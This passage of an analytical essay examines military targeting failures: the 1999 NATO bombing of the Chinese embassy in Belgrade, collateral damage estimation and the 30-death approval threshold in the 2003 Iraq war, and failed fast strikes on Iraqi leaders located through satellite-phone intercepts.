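The American and British governments denied the report. *The Observer* returned to the story in November and now described the attack as a warning to Milosevic not to seek foreign help. The World Socialist Web Site's *Fresh evidence that NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy in Belgrade was deliberate* (1999) called the newspaper's material new evidence.

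Some of the official arguments against this are weaker than others. Pickering pointed out that the United States needed China's support in the UN Security Council to settle the war and had nothing to gain from bombing its embassy. That is a good reason to doubt that Clinton ordered it, but *The Observer*'s sources had described a military motive that might have persuaded a commander. Pickering also thought a conspiracy inconceivable because some of the database errors dated from 1997. Those earlier errors help explain why the checks failed, but not why an officer chose that building in April 1999.

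The evidence from people outside the administration carries more weight. The House committee's staff read the original targeting documents, and the committee interviewed the CIA officer who had made the calls and the officers who received them. Its Republican chairman, Porter Goss, concluded that nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy. Salon (2000) reports that William Arkin, a military analyst who had criticised NATO's choice of targets, studied the bomb sites and also decided that *The Observer* was wrong. The *New York Times* conducted about thirty interviews and found no evidence of a deliberate act, but In These Times (2000), a left-wing American magazine, argued that a close reading of the article left doubts about the official story.

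An accident seems the more likely explanation. The claim of a deliberate attack rests on anonymous sources, who said the embassy had been removed from the no-strike list. This contradicts the official account, in which Tenet and Pickering said it was on the list at the wrong address. The list was secret, so outsiders could not check. But the official account describes a detailed and embarrassing sequence of errors, and congressional investigators with access to the files accepted it. The damage to the intelligence centre is weak evidence of intent, since five bombs of that size would probably have destroyed much of whatever the building held.

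### Punishment, compensation and the tribunal

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others, including a senior officer and four managers. According to Swan (2000), in the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy*, the six received penalties such as warnings or letters of reprimand, which barred them from raises and promotions for a year. A lawyer for one of them called his client a scapegoat for a faulty system. One of those the agency blamed later sued under a pseudonym. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports his claim that his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade firsthand. The Independent reported that Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts.

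In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and wounded, and in December it agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the UN tribunal, the ICTY, found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object. It did not blame the aircrew, because they had been given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information, and it advised against an investigation. It did not discuss whether those officials had been reckless. Its account of the error largely repeats what Pickering and Tenet had already said publicly.

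Whether the United States took every feasible precaution to verify the target is a separate question. Pickering argued that nobody had reason to look for the Chinese embassy, because nobody intended to attack it. This defence is fair to the officer who was looking for the directorate. It is much less convincing for the no-strike list, because the list existed to record where such places were and the embassy's address was in the phone book.

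### Did the demand for targets cause the mistake?

Tenet told the committee that he would not hide behind "stretched resources or time pressures". He put much of the blame on databases that managers had neglected for years while they moved staff to current operations. Updates were often the first work to stop when resources were short. Tenet had known about the problem before the bombing. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reports that a secret paper Tenet issued two months earlier, in March 1999, called for accurate databases that did not depend on a rush of work after a crisis began.

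The dates partly support him. About three weeks passed between the work on the maps and the strike, and one of the officials at the Pentagon briefing said the target had been under evaluation for a considerable time. Another month would not have helped reviewers who checked the coordinates against the same database and the embassy's location against the same outdated list. One official said that staff always have to weigh speed against checking one more map or source, and that many of the same people had been working on targets in both Iraq and Yugoslavia. He did not say that anyone had skipped a check on this target because of these pressures.

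There is better evidence that the demand for targets drew the CIA into targeting. Heather Wilson, a Republican on the committee, asked whether anyone had pressed for more targets, and Hamre answered "Yes". He said the Pentagon was looking for more ways to stop the Yugoslav war effort. Tenet thought the CIA's involvement had begun in March, when the military command indicated that it was looking for targets. The directorate was the only target the CIA nominated.

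Commanders wanted more targets, and the CIA nominated one although it had no procedure for doing so. Nobody at the hearing connected the nomination to Clark's goal of 2,000 targets, and the CIA may have had its own reasons, since the Yugoslav directorate had long been a concern. According to AFIO, the man the CIA dismissed was a retired Army officer on contract to its non-proliferation division. If he was also the one who worked on the maps, his Army training might explain the method used to locate the building.

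Demand for targets was probably a cause of the accident in this indirect sense, but haste in reviewing this building probably was not. The schedule did matter at the end, because if the strike had been planned for the following week, the officer who telephoned Naples would have had time to reach the right person and show what he had found, though he would still have needed to hear about the target by chance.

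### Remedies

Hamre suggested that each target folder should explain how the analyst located the target, with stricter standards for office buildings than for places that are hard to mistake, such as oil refineries. At the hearing he added that the folder should also state how confident the analyst was. The Joint Staff would now review every target nominated in Washington.

Tenet wanted to go further and require people who had served in a city, such as the CIA's station chief and the defence attaché, to look at the pictures and sign off on what each building was. Hamre replied that the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, and that in another war of that size it would be much harder to find someone with first-hand knowledge to look at every target. Both men agreed that such people should at least help to compile the no-strike list.

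An accurate no-strike list would have saved the embassy, but it would not have corrected the mistake on the map. If the officer's lines had led to a furniture factory instead, the list would probably not have stopped the attack. Hamre took comfort that this was the only known case, among some 900 targets, in which planners had placed a target in the wrong building. But other cases may have gone unrecognised, because his department had not yet established the cause of 14 of its 30 recorded cases of unintended damage, and no foreign ministry would have demanded an explanation for the bombing of a furniture factory.

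## Iraq 2003: estimating civilian deaths and approving the highest-risk strikes

American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 to overthrow Saddam Hussein's government, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command, ran the war, and Lieutenant General Michael Moseley of the US Air Force commanded the air campaign. They did not face the shortage of targets that had troubled Clark in Kosovo, because American staff had been studying Iraq since the Gulf War of 1991. Planners started with more than 11,000 aimpoints.

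Two weeks before the invasion, a senior officer at Central Command said that precise weapons would keep civilian casualties lower than in any earlier war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Killings Would Be Minimal, Defense Officials Say*, the Bush administration feared that a high toll would increase opposition to American policy abroad and make Iraq harder to rebuild. Some Air Force officials had complained that checks to protect civilians slowed strikes in Afghanistan, and by some reports caused them to miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. For Iraq, staff could do much of this checking in advance. A Central Command official quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the air war* (2003) said that every preplanned target had a collateral damage estimate many months before the war.

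### From a plan of attack to a number

The best public guide to the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01, 2009). It dates from six years after the invasion, so staff in 2003 may have done some things differently, but it covers the same inputs that officials described at the time.

Staff estimate the harm from a particular plan of attack, starting with the weapon, its fuze, and the angle and direction of its approach. A 2,000-pound bomb that explodes on a roof throws fragments across the street, but with a delayed fuze it explodes in the basement, where the walls and the ground stop many of them. Direction matters because bombs tend to land beyond the aimpoint rather than short of it, and most of the lethal fragments fly forwards.

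On a map or satellite picture, staff then mark the area in which the weapon could hurt people or damage buildings. They list the buildings inside it and find out, as far as they can, what each is made of and what people use it for. A table supplies an assumed number of occupants for a building of that type and size, with different figures for day and night. Finally, staff estimate what share of those people the attack would harm, and add up the results. In simplified form:

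*expected casualties = the sum, over all nearby buildings, of floor area × people per square metre × share of them harmed*

If the figure is too high, staff change the plan and calculate again. The Joint Chiefs describe five ways to do this, most of which have drawbacks. A delayed fuze lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, which contains fragments but throws up debris from the crater. A bomb that bursts in the air spares buildings but endangers anyone outdoors. Staff can also turn the line of attack away from a school, move the aimpoint to the far side of the target, or take account of a solid building in between. A smaller bomb affects a smaller area but may fail to destroy the target. Changing the time of the strike isn't one of the five, because it affects only the number of people staff assume to be nearby.

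### What "Bugsplat" added

In 2003 the Air Force used a computer model to compare these choices. According to press reports before the invasion, it was nicknamed "Bugsplat" because the blotches it drew on a map to show the likely damage looked like squashed insects. Its formal name appears to have been the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage, which the Joint Chiefs still listed as an approved tool in 2009.

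Older methods commonly represented the danger as a circle around the aimpoint, which treated a clinic behind the falling bomb as being in as much danger as one in front. The program instead drew irregular shapes that depended on the type of bomb and how it arrived, so a planner could see, for example, that an attack from the north would endanger a clinic but one from the east would not. This made some strikes safer, and it probably made others possible that a circle would have ruled out, as better forecasts of broken glass had done in Belgrade.

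The Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the program could also model the effects quickly enough for staff to produce an estimate when a target turned up during the war. But it calculated how bombs would behave and could not be used to determine who was at home.

### An invented example

Suppose an Iraqi army signals office stands in a town, with a market hall beside it and a block of flats further down the street. All the numbers here are invented. The hall has 1,000 square metres of floor. The occupancy table assumes ten people per 100 square metres by day and none at night, so the estimate for the hall is 100 people by day. The flats hold 40 people by day and 120 at night. Strikes that would probably kill more than 30 civilians need the defense secretary's approval.

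The first plan is to drop a 2,000-pound bomb at 11 a.m. Staff expect it to kill 50 percent of the people in the hall and 30 percent of those in the flats. A 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuze would kill 35 percent in the hall and 5 percent in the flats.

| Plan (invented figures) | Deaths in the market hall | Deaths in the flats | Total | Defense secretary's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-pound bomb, 11 a.m. | 100 × 50% = 50 | 40 × 30% = 12 | 62 | Needed |
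| 2,000-pound bomb, 2 a.m. | 0 | 120 × 30% = 36 | 36 | Needed |
| 500-pound bomb, 11 a.m. | 100 × 35% = 35 | 40 × 5% = 2 | 37 | Needed |
| 500-pound bomb, 2 a.m. | 0 | 120 × 5% = 6 | 6 | Not needed |

Striking at night with a smaller bomb lowers the estimate of civilian deaths from 62 to 6, so a general in the region can approve the strike. Either change alone would leave the estimate too high. At night, the large bomb would still endanger people in the flats, which fill up as the hall empties. The hall is so close that even the smaller bomb would endanger people there by day.

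That is a real improvement if the assumptions hold. But suppose 100 people from the flats begin sleeping in the market hall once the bombing starts, because its walls are thicker. The small bomb at two in the morning would then kill 35 people in the hall and one in the flats, while the general would still see an estimate of 6.

### The formal levels

The 2009 instruction arranges the work in five levels, and an analyst stops at the first one that gives a "low" result. For a target that aircraft will attack with guided bombs, the levels are roughly these:

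| Level | What the analyst does | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the target and looks for civilians and protected places within reach of any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Looks again, using the longest reach of any guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Chooses a warhead and fuze and measures the distance to the nearest civilian building | That warhead, or one with a shorter reach |
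| 4 | Considers how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | That warhead, with a delayed fuze and a set line of attack |
| 5 | Estimates how many civilians the attack would kill or injure | The commander weighs the figure or refers the decision upwards |

Unlike "Bugsplat", the levels rely largely on circles. The instruction gives a cautiously large radius for each weapon, which allows for both the bomb's inaccuracy and uncertainty about the target's position. If 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the coordinates are within 8 metres of the true position 90 percent of the time, the combined error is √(6² + 8²), or 10 metres (again, invented figures). This allowance covers ordinary imprecision, but would not have covered the 300-metre error behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy.

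People can still get hurt when the result is low. At the first three levels, a low result means that a person standing in the open at the nearest place of concern would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious or fatal wound. At level 4, it means that nearby buildings would have less than a 1 percent chance of structural damage, and the test assumes that the civilians are indoors.

The analyst estimates casualties only at Level 5, when some harm looks unavoidable or the target is of a kind that always requires an estimate. Buildings with both military and civilian uses always require one, and the analyst counts everyone inside them as a civilian casualty. Many targets therefore never receive an estimate, and a threshold of 30 can affect only the small group that do.

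### The strikes that went to Rumsfeld

In July 2003, Moseley and a senior aide briefed American and allied officers in Nevada on the lessons of the war. *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon 2003), a *New York Times* article on the briefing, reported that air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

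A threshold of 30 is much better supported than the 50 given in some later accounts. One source of the higher figure is a written question to the Pentagon from Senator John Kerry in 2009, which the website Common Dreams reprinted. The question cites the same *New York Times* article for a rule about strikes expected to kill 50 or more. The archived text of the article gives 30 as the threshold and 50 as the approximate number of strikes, so whoever drafted the question probably confused the two. *The Washington Post*, which Human Rights Watch cites, also reported 30 on the same day, though both newspapers may have relied on the same briefing.

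The number of strikes is harder to reconcile with what another Central Command official told Human Rights Watch. He described a list of 24 to 28 targets with high estimates of civilian deaths, all connected with the command of Iraqi forces. Officers briefed President Bush on each target, including how many civilians a strike might kill even if everything went well, and the coalition eventually hit 20 of them. The official may have been describing a prewar list, to which commanders added proposals once the war began. Several strikes on one target could also explain part of the gap. It is also unclear whether "high" on this list meant more than 30 deaths.

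Whichever number is right, Rumsfeld reviewed very few of the war's strikes. Gordon gives a total of about 20,000, so 50 would be one in 400. Most of the others were attacks on Iraqi ground forces, often away from towns, but some must have been expected to kill ten or twenty civilians. Under this rule, officers below the defense secretary could approve those strikes.

If the reports are accurate, the approved strikes were expected to kill more than 1,500 civilians in total (50 strikes at 30 each). This is not a count of people killed. Nobody has published the individual estimates or said how many of the approved strikes took place.

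### How well the method worked

Human Rights Watch sent investigators to Iraq for a month after the invasion. They concluded that the estimates had mostly worked well, especially for preplanned targets, and that in most cases the bombing had done little harm to civilians. The main exception was attacks on targets that emerged during the war, especially the hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. A Defense Department source said staff had not always made adequate estimates for the strikes on leaders.

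This is fairly strong evidence, because Human Rights Watch had criticised NATO over Kosovo and strongly criticised other parts of the Iraq campaign. Its investigators also saw signs of the method in how the coalition attacked. Aircraft bombed at night, used delayed fuzes and weapons that penetrated before exploding, and approached from angles chosen with schools and hospitals in mind. The coalition had also learned to keep most air-dropped cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, away from towns.

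It is much less clear how much of the credit belongs to the estimates. Nearly two-thirds of the 29,199 bombs that American and British aircraft dropped were guided, compared with about a third in Kosovo. Planners had also had years to study many of the buildings. A fair test of the estimates would compare the forecast for each strike with the number of people it killed, but no such comparison is public. The armed forces may not have been able to make one, since a Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that their system for assessing strikes afterwards was "broken" and could not keep up with the war. Defense Daily, a trade publication, later reported an argument for checking whether the method's forecasts are consistently too high or too low. If they are too high, correcting them would allow strikes that commanders now needlessly reject.

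### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation depends on staff having identified the target correctly. In an ordinary estimate for a military building, they count the civilians around it but not the soldiers inside. If the signals office in the example is really a boarding school, the estimate omits every pupil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2009 that, according to recent operational reports, misidentified targets caused most collateral damage incidents. A more accurate blast model would have prevented few of those deaths.

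Occupancy figures are another weak point. The Joint Chiefs exclude people whose presence staff can't predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars, although commanders are still supposed to look for crowds. Satellite pictures may be up to 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests the area has changed. Those limits are reasonable for locating buildings, but the number of people inside can change in an afternoon, and many families move in with relatives when a war starts.

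The US Army's artillery had a similar problem in 2003. When Iraqi guns fired, the Third Infantry Division often had to fire back without knowing whether civilians were near the guns. The division had loaded its computers with a no-strike list of 12,700 sites, which included schools and hospitals but not residential neighbourhoods. It also sent lawyers into the field to review attacks, but they relied on pre-war population figures. Their senior officer, Colonel Cayce, told Human Rights Watch that he tried to restrict cluster strikes on populated areas to the night, "hoping kids were hunkered down". Human Rights Watch thought the lawyers should have challenged some of the strikes they let through.

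The method also assumes that the weapon works and that the attacker's bomb is the main source of the explosion. The tables give the reach of each American warhead. Analysts check for chemical plants and other known hazards, and a separate agency models how a toxic cloud would spread. But if fighters have secretly filled a cellar with explosives, the blast may bring down houses well outside the area the analyst marked. The Joint Chiefs also admitted that they had not yet worked out how far blast throws debris, although troops had seen that it seriously endangered civilians.

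The estimates also largely leave out harm that comes later. On 22 March, American cruise missiles scattered carbon fibres over an electrical transformer station at Nasiriyya, in southern Iraq. The aim, as in Serbia, was to cut the power only briefly, but the short circuit started a fire that destroyed three transformers. An aircraft attacked a second station the next day, and the city lost power for 30 days.

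Human Rights Watch found that nobody died directly from the loss of power. But the hospital had to cut some services to keep treating the wounded, and the city could not purify its water without power, which led to diarrhoeal infections. An estimate of deaths from blast and fragments could accurately have been zero for both attacks. The law's proportionality test is harder to satisfy, because a month without clean water is foreseeable harm if the attacker expects the power to stay off that long. The attackers apparently expected a short interruption, at least from the carbon fibres. Human Rights Watch also could not see what military advantage the attacks offered.

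The Joint Chiefs acknowledge most of these limits, calling the method a mixture of science and art and warning commanders not to mistake its results for the truth. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, likewise presents the French version as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction. This is sensible as long as the commander hears about the uncertainty. The American instruction requires staff to explain the assumptions behind any measures used to reduce the harm. But who approves a strike depends on a single number, so a strike expected to kill 29 civilians and one expected to kill 31 go to different offices for approval.

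### Did the threshold restrain strikes?

Rumsfeld approved every strike sent to him, so the threshold may not have restrained anyone. If a senior official never rejects a proposal, the review may be little more than a signature. Officers may also come to treat a threshold as an allowance and assume that thirty deaths are acceptable because nobody in Washington has to hear about them, although the law grants no such allowance.

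The rule also applied to each strike separately. Forty strikes with an estimate of 25 deaths each would total 1,000 expected deaths, and none would have needed Rumsfeld's approval.

An estimate can also fall below a threshold while the danger stays the same. In the example, the estimate for the large bomb at two in the morning was 36 deaths. Suppose the analyst is unsure whether the flats are brick or concrete, and assumes concrete. If that lowers the expected share of deaths from 30 to 20 percent, the estimate falls to 24. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that assuming a stronger building may produce a lower figure, and ask analysts to be consistent and record their assumptions. An honest analyst could assume either material, but one who knows that the general wants the strike that night has a reason to assume concrete.

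However, Rumsfeld saw only the proposals that had survived earlier decisions. Central Command's planners dropped many of their original aimpoints and changed the plans for many others to reduce the expected harm, perhaps partly because they didn't want to defend a high estimate to him. Very little can be inferred from the perfect approval rate alone, since it could mean either that staff had already removed the proposals he was likely to refuse or that he approved whatever he received.

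There are good reasons to involve senior people in the riskiest strikes. According to the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, they usually understand the wider war better and can therefore judge more accurately what a strike would achieve. They also control more aircraft and surveillance, and can order extra precautions. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights before joining Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that a cut-off value forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. American doctrine dropped the term in 2018, and she feared that this discussion would not take place without something similar. Without the number, an officer would still have to decide how many deaths a target was worth, but might never have to write it down.

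The 2003 threshold probably restrained some strikes, mostly by making planners look for a smaller bomb or a later hour before they sent a proposal to Washington. They needed time and suitable weapons to do this. Staff had months to plan strikes on the command posts on the prewar list. An officer with half an hour and one aircraft overhead has few ways to reduce the harm, and the easiest way to bring the estimate below 30 is to change an assumption.

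The Pentagon's files could settle much of the argument. If they contain many estimates of 28 or 29 civilian deaths but few of 31 or 32, that would suggest staff were adjusting either their plans or their figures to avoid review, and the folders would show which. In 2009, Kerry asked whether the rule still applied in Afghanistan and which officials approved such strikes. The published record of the hearing gives the Pentagon's answer only as "deleted".

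## Iraq 2003: fast strikes on Iraqi leaders

The first air strike of the war was not part of the long-term plan. An informant had told the CIA that Saddam Hussein was at a farm in al-Dura, in south-eastern Baghdad. On 20 March 2003 two F-117 stealth fighters dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a supposed bunker there, and up to forty cruise missiles hit the rest of the farm. The American military later acknowledged that there was no bunker, and Saddam gave a television interview within days. The strike killed one civilian and wounded fourteen.

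Over the next three weeks, American aircraft kept trying to kill Iraqi leaders. The same law applied as for strikes on command posts, and strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians still went to Rumsfeld for approval. But staff had studied the command posts for months, and now they had minutes to find out whether they had the right house.

### The team for urgent targets

Moseley's air operations centre was at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Its staff grew from 672 before the war to 1,966 on 21 March, and only about 43 percent of those 1,966 had formal training for such a centre. These figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report that Moseley signed on 30 April. Moseley and Franks's command treated three kinds of target as time-sensitive: Iraqi leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. Staff handled these targets in the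 six steps that American doctrine still uses (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess).

A team in the centre worked on these targets around the clock. According to StrategyPage (2003), a military news website, the team had software to analyse a target, choose a weapon and find the nearest bomber carrying it, and could divert that bomber. A strike sometimes took twenty minutes but usually took closer to an hour.

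The team also estimated the harm to civilians. Master Sergeant Douglas Frickey, the team's senior enlisted member, said in a military press article, *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), that high estimates went up the chain of command for these targets too. He also said that the only training in making the estimates was on the job.

Lawyers still reviewed the targets, but much faster. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then a senior operations officer on the Joint Staff, told reporters during the war that urgent targets had to fit criteria that staff had thought out beforehand. This works for only part of the review, because lawyers can decide months ahead that Saddam, as commander of the Iraqi armed forces, is a lawful target, but they can't know that far ahead which house he will be in.

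The procedure was also fairly new. U.S. Joint Forces Command (2002) issued a handbook on rapid strikes a year before the invasion. The handbook was not doctrine, and the doctrine it referred to covered time-sensitive targets in an appendix. In August 2003 an Air Force study of the war in Afghanistan found no single authoritative doctrine for such strikes and no way to measure how well the process worked.

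The Air Force counted these missions between 19 March and 18 April:

| Kind of target | Missions |
|---|---|
| Iraqi leaders | 50 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 102 |
| Terrorists | 4 |
| All time-sensitive targets | 156 |
| Other dynamic targets | 686 |

The 686 were attacks on mobile or otherwise important targets, for which the centre redirected aircraft already in the air. There were other unplanned strikes in the war. Nearly four-fifths of the aimpoints that aircraft hit were in a separate category, in which pilots attacked Iraqi forces in an assigned area or close to coalition troops. Many of those strikes would also count as dynamic targeting today.

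Fast strikes on Iraqi forces in the field seem to have killed few civilians. Human Rights Watch found no civilian deaths from them except where aircraft had used cluster bombs. It knew of only one report of an aircraft hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, a bus crossing a bridge that was under attack. The record in Kosovo was much worse, with pilots repeatedly bombing refugee convoys. Speed alone therefore can't explain what went wrong in the strikes on Iraqi leaders. Unlike a tank in the desert, the people inside a house are usually hidden from a pilot.

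### What investigators found at four sites

The main public study of the leadership strikes is Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003). Three researchers visited ten Iraqi cities between 29 April and 1 June. They examined craters and bomb fragments, recorded GPS coordinates and read hospital records. With colleagues, they conducted more than 200 interviews, including with victims' families, doctors and coalition personnel. The team's military analyst, Marc Garlasco, had worked on Iraq as an intelligence officer in the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

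They concluded that none of the 50 strikes had killed the leader it targeted. The number 50 comes from the Air Force's table, so the two reports are not independent counts. These strikes are a different group from the 50 or so proposals that went to Rumsfeld because of their high casualty estimates, though some strikes may belong to both. The researchers counted 42 civilian deaths at four sites where they could establish the intended target.

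| Site | Intended target | Weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs, up to 40 cruise missiles | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid, who commanded southern Iraq | Probably two 500-pound laser-guided bombs | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs | About 18 |
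| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, about 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Two bombs | 6 |

These deaths can't be extrapolated to all 50 strikes, because the researchers went where they had heard of civilian casualties. But the count of 42 may be too low for the places they investigated. Four strikes at al-Rashidiyya, north of Baghdad, killed 43 civilians on 6 April, and a strike at al-Shatra two days earlier killed six. Residents of al-Rashidiyya had heard rumours that Saddam was nearby, and al-Majid may have been the target at al-Shatra, but the researchers couldn't confirm that leaders were the targets in either place. If they were in both, the known total would be 91.

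In Basra, the first bomb apparently missed by a few hundred metres and hit a road. The second destroyed the target and the houses on either side. Thirteen members of the Hamudi family were sheltering in a reinforced concrete room in one of those houses, and ten died. Neighbours disagreed about whether Iraqi intelligence officers had been using the target building, but none had seen al-Majid. British officials at first reported him dead, but coalition forces captured him in August.

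### Positions from satellite phones

Many Iraqi leaders used Thuraya satellite phones. Each contained a GPS chip, and American intelligence could intercept the phone's coordinates. According to the manufacturer, these were accurate only to within 100 metres. The caller could therefore be anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres, which in a city could contain dozens of houses.

The bombs were far more accurate than this. Half of the satellite-guided bombs of the type dropped on Mansur should land within 13 metres of the aimpoint. Combining the two errors in the way the Joint Chiefs later prescribed gives:

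*√(13² + 100²) ≈ 101 metres*

This figure is rough, because the two accuracies measure error in slightly different ways. But even a perfect bomb would have reduced the combined error by only about a metre.

Even an exact position would not have reliably located a leader. The phones needed a clear view of the sky, so the position showed where someone had stood outdoors to make a call, which was not necessarily where he was staying. It also did not identify the caller. Human Rights Watch thought that analysts might have matched callers' voices to a database, but did not know. Iraqi leaders had reason to expect that the Americans were listening, since newspapers had reported that the United States hunted al-Qaeda through Thuraya phones. On 3 April Central Command told its troops to stop using Thuraya on the battlefield because intelligence suggested that the service had been compromised. The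 leaders could have left their phones in other people's neighbourhoods, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Pentagon maintained that it had other sources to support the phone data. It may also have been able to locate phones more accurately than the manufacturer's figure suggests. Human Rights Watch had to piece together how the targeting worked from press reports and a few officials. It accepted that analysts had looked for corroboration, and that informants had reportedly provided it for three of the four strikes. But the informants seem to have been wrong all three times.

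### Mansur, 7 April

The strike on Mansur, a residential district of Baghdad, followed a report that Saddam was meeting one or both of his sons there. American intelligence had reportedly intercepted a Thuraya satellite phone call, and an informant reportedly confirmed the meeting. The bombs hit 45 minutes after the first report.

A B-1B bomber needed about 12 of those minutes to fly to the target. In the remaining 33, staff had to interpret the intelligence, choose an aimpoint and weapons, estimate the harm to civilians, prepare the mission and get a decision from the chain of command at Central Command. A Defense Department official later told Human Rights Watch that the collateral damage estimate had been inadequate because there was too little time.

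The bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs. They left a huge crater where three homes had stood and, according to residents and press reports, killed about 18 civilians. Ahmad al-Sibi, who lived behind the crater, saw the houses fall and said there was no sign that Saddam or anyone from the government had been there.

McChrystal presented the 45 minutes as an achievement. He also admitted that the Pentagon did not know who had been in the building and that its damage assessment so far was "essentially a hole in the ground". In May Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought the strike had killed Saddam, and that Saddam had been seen being dug out of the rubble. The government later judged that Saddam had probably survived, because recordings broadcast after the strike seemed authentic.

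### The estimate, the intelligence or the clock?

The inadequate estimate probably mattered less than the mistake about Saddam. If staff had taken another hour and forecast 18 deaths, the strike would have been below the threshold of 30 and would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval on those grounds. If they had forecast 40, he would have had to decide, but he refused none of the proposals that Moseley's officers described, and it is hard to believe that he would have refused one to kill Saddam. A careful estimate might have led planners to use fewer or smaller bombs, which could have saved some of the neighbours, but doubt about a target's exact position is also a reason to use more explosive.

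The poor estimate did weaken the approval process, because the rule meant to send the riskiest strikes to Washington depended on work that staff had not had time to do properly.

In Karrada, even a good casualty estimate might not have helped. The family had been staying with relatives a mile away and had gone home that night to collect some belongings. The six people who died were inside the house that the military took for Watban's hiding place. Analysts who believed he was there would have concentrated on the neighbours, and the house next door was empty. In Basra, by contrast, most of the dead were in the houses beside the target. Human Rights Watch thought that staff had probably estimated the casualties there and that commanders had accepted a high estimate because of al-Majid's importance.

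The intelligence failed first, and only that failure could explain why the strikes also achieved nothing. Slate reached the same conclusion, although its claim that the bombs landed exactly where crews aimed them does not fit the first bomb in Basra.

Lack of time made bad intelligence harder to detect. With another hour before the Mansur strike, staff might have questioned the informant again or watched who came and went. But more time would not have made a Thuraya position more exact. If Saddam had been there, he might also have left, so the time limit was partly real, unlike one that a headquarters creates by demanding more targets. However, the Defense Department official spoke of "perceived" time constraints across the leadership strikes, and it is unclear whether anyone involved in the Mansur strike had evidence of how long the meeting would last.

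### Does a valuable target justify more doubt?

When Human Rights Watch published its findings in December 2003, a Central Command spokesman replied that the military had used "precise methodology and extreme caution" in choosing targets. That same week, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was asked about children killed in air raids in Afghanistan. He said that every strike carries risks and called the vetting "exquisite", which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of Mansur.

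The most natural defence of the strikes is that an important and fleeting target justifies acting on weaker evidence. Neither man quite argued this, though McChrystal came closer when he said that some fleeting targets required very fast action. Killing Saddam on 20 March might have ended the war before most of the fighting. Using records from about half of Iraq's hospitals, the Associated Press later counted 3,240 civilian deaths in the first month of the war. Even a small chance of ending it early could therefore have been very valuable, and commanders who waited for certainty would have lost that chance.

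The law permits attacks on military leaders, and proportionality depends on what the attacker expects, not on how the attack turns out. Human Rights Watch chose not to assess the military advantage of any strike. It objected on legal grounds that imprecise target locations may have made some strikes indiscriminate, and that continuing the strikes despite repeated failure could amount to neglecting feasible precautions.

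The defence is much weaker for Mansur than for al-Dura. American troops had entered Baghdad two days before the Mansur strike, and the city fell two days after it. Saddam's death might still have persuaded some units to stop fighting, but it could no longer have prevented the invasion.

It also requires a reasonable chance of success, and the results suggest that the chance was very small. If each strike had independently had a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, the probability of 50 failures in a row would have been about one in 200. With a one-in-twenty chance, it would have been about 8 percent. The strikes were not really independent, since many relied on the same kind of intelligence, but that would mean that one faulty method had spoiled many of them. If one strike in twenty succeeded and each killed as many civilians as the one at Mansur, commanders should expect to kill about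 360 civilians for each leader killed. It is arguable whether Saddam was worth that many lives, but Watban surely was not.

Commanders did not have these results on 20 March and could not have known then how poor the intelligence was. Each failure gave them more reason to doubt it, but they often did not know that a strike had failed. A Central Command official described the system for assessing strikes as "broken", and al-Majid's supposed death looked like a success. Human Rights Watch thought that a working system would have led the military to stop well before the fiftieth attempt. After the failures had become known, one military leader defended the strikes, saying that they had "demonstrated U.S. resolve and capabilities".

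Human Rights Watch wanted the United States to suspend such strikes until it had corrected the faults, and never to rely on satellite-phone intercepts alone. It suggested armed Predator drones as one alternative, because their crews can watch the target during the attack. That would help if the target were in a car or a courtyard, but the crews can't see through a roof. Capturing leaders took longer than bombing them but worked better. By mid-November, 40 of the 55 Iraqis on the American most-wanted list had surrendered or been captured or killed, though Saddam was still at large.

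## The campaign against ISIS: how approval moved down the chain of command

ISIS captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, and the United States began bombing the group on 8 August. President Barack Obama did not want another large American ground war, so coalition aircraft mainly supported Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian troops. Most strikes were dynamic, because planners could not schedule a strike days ahead on a gunner who had just opened fire.

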